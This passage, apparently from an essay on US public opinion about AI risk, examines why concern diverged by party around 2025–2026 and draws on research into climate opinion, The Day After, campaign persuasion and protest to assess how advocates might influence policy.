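The rows use different questions, so their gaps can't be read as a single trend line. Still, the right was more worried in 2023, the two sides were level by mid-2025, and the left has been more worried in every 2026 reading here. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In December Trump signed an order meant to override state AI laws, and Sanders called for a halt to new data centres. The timing is consistent with people taking cues from their parties, though many other events that winter could also explain the shift.

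A related possibility is that people worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust whoever is in charge of it, even if they don't copy a leader's view of AI. Republicans were more worried under President Biden, and Democrats are more worried under Trump, who has surrounded himself with technology executives. If distrust explains the gap, it should shrink or reverse when a Democrat becomes president, but it should last if liberals have taken on a belief about AI itself.

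Differences in use explain little of the 17-point gap. In March 2026, YouGov found that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. If regular use lowered fear by ten points, as a single session did in the British experiment, that difference in use would account for about one point of the gap.

Concern about the environment could matter more. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans were also highly concerned. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people who read about AI's electricity use became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, so worry about one effect of AI can evidently increase worry about others. But Democrats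 may have learned to connect AI with the environment from their politicians, in which case their concern partly reflects party signals.

Jobs and age are weaker explanations. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes growing worry about jobs, and young adults are more liberal than their elders. But suppose under-30s are 30% of liberals and 15% of conservatives. If concern rose by 20 points among under-30s and nobody else, it would rise by six points among liberals and three among conservatives. That three-point difference would leave most of the gap unexplained, and conservatives' concern didn't actually rise.

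The signals also don't divide neatly by party. Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Bannon headlined the same Washington forum on AI in mid-September. Party mattered little in that week's CBS News poll, but people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Party signals are probably the best single explanation of why the two sides diverged, but they do less to explain the large amount of worry that the sides share. An experiment could test the signals' effect directly by telling a random half of respondents where Trump and Sanders stand before asking about a ban. Published polls on AI and extinction have not yet done this.

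### Climate change, nuclear war and election campaigns

Researchers have studied advocacy on older issues much more closely. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of American concern from 2002 to 2010. They compared the index with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, the economy, and what politicians and advocates were doing. Political signals and the economy mattered most. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made more statements about the climate and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national opinion, and publishing more science had very little effect.

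If public opinion on AI works the same way, incidents and expert warnings will matter mainly when politicians take them up. But the evidence for this is limited. Nine years of data give only 36 quarters in which to compare a long list of explanations, and politicians talk more about subjects that voters already care about. National averages could also hide the weather's effect on opinion in the places it hit.

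*The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues cite as a success, drew about 100 million American viewers on 20 November 1983. William Adams and colleagues interviewed people nationally just before and just after the broadcast, and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed a single group of people both before and after it, and also found little overall change in political attitudes. The film had more effect on how much people thought and worried about nuclear war.

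Most viewers already believed that a nuclear war would be terrible, so they had little to learn from the film. Many people have never seriously considered a catastrophe caused by AI, so a film about one could affect them more. But a single broadcast can no longer reach nearly half of the country in an evening. ABC also followed the film with a debate in which prominent guests defended nuclear deterrence, while Trippenbach and colleagues' rival messages were not followed by anything similar.

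Election research is even more discouraging for advertisers. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on visits, calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate was that these had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. Contact months before an election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded by election day.

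The result applies mainly where voters can rely on party labels. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters don't have that cue. Until recently, they didn't have it on advanced AI either, so campaigners may have had an opportunity that the growing party split is closing. Conversation may also work better than advertising. In an earlier experiment by Broockman and Kalla, ten-minute doorstep talks reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. But spending ten minutes with each voter is very expensive, which makes it hard to reach many people.

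Research on disruptive protest has found mixed effects. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in a series of experiments that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, made people like the movement less. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after a real protest, in which the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that had no part in the protest, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies didn't change. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, so something else that week could have caused the rise. If the protest did cause it, a hunger strike outside an AI company might help a more conventional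 campaign for regulation while making the strikers themselves less popular.

### Influence without persuasion

Support for regulating AI was already high, so advocates may gain more by making people care about the issue than by changing their views. The midterms showed how quickly that can happen. In late spring, only 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues. By November, CBS News found, data centres were a major factor for more than half. The questions aren't comparable, because a voter can have many major factors but only two top issues. But 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit, and local campaigners first had to put the question to voters.

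News coverage can also bring a campaign to many people who would never encounter it directly. Few Americans will have read Amodei's essay of September 2026, but most said they had followed news of the industry's calls for a slowdown. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s changed what newspapers and Congress discussed, and that counties near them became slightly more Democratic. Wasow also found that violent protests pushed coverage and voters towards law and order. These results suggest that campaigners can attract coverage without fully controlling what it is about.

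A third route to influence is through a few powerful people. Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country needed to do all it could to have a deterrent, which wasn't the conclusion the peace movement had hoped for. Employees can also influence powerful people. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after strong objections from OpenAI staff, so a letter from employees could matter even if the public never hears of it.

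Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat, used his victory speech in November to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. If Brulle and colleagues are right, speeches like that will move more voters than another open letter, but mostly voters on Ossoff's side. Making AI a Democratic issue could raise national concern but make it harder to pass a law, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

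The industry has the easier task because it can keep the present rules by blocking new legislation. It can do this even if nearly everyone wants more regulation, as long as few politicians expect to lose their seats over the issue. But spending on a candidate doesn't guarantee that the candidate will oppose regulation. Leading the Future's super PAC spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI regulation that its donors oppose.
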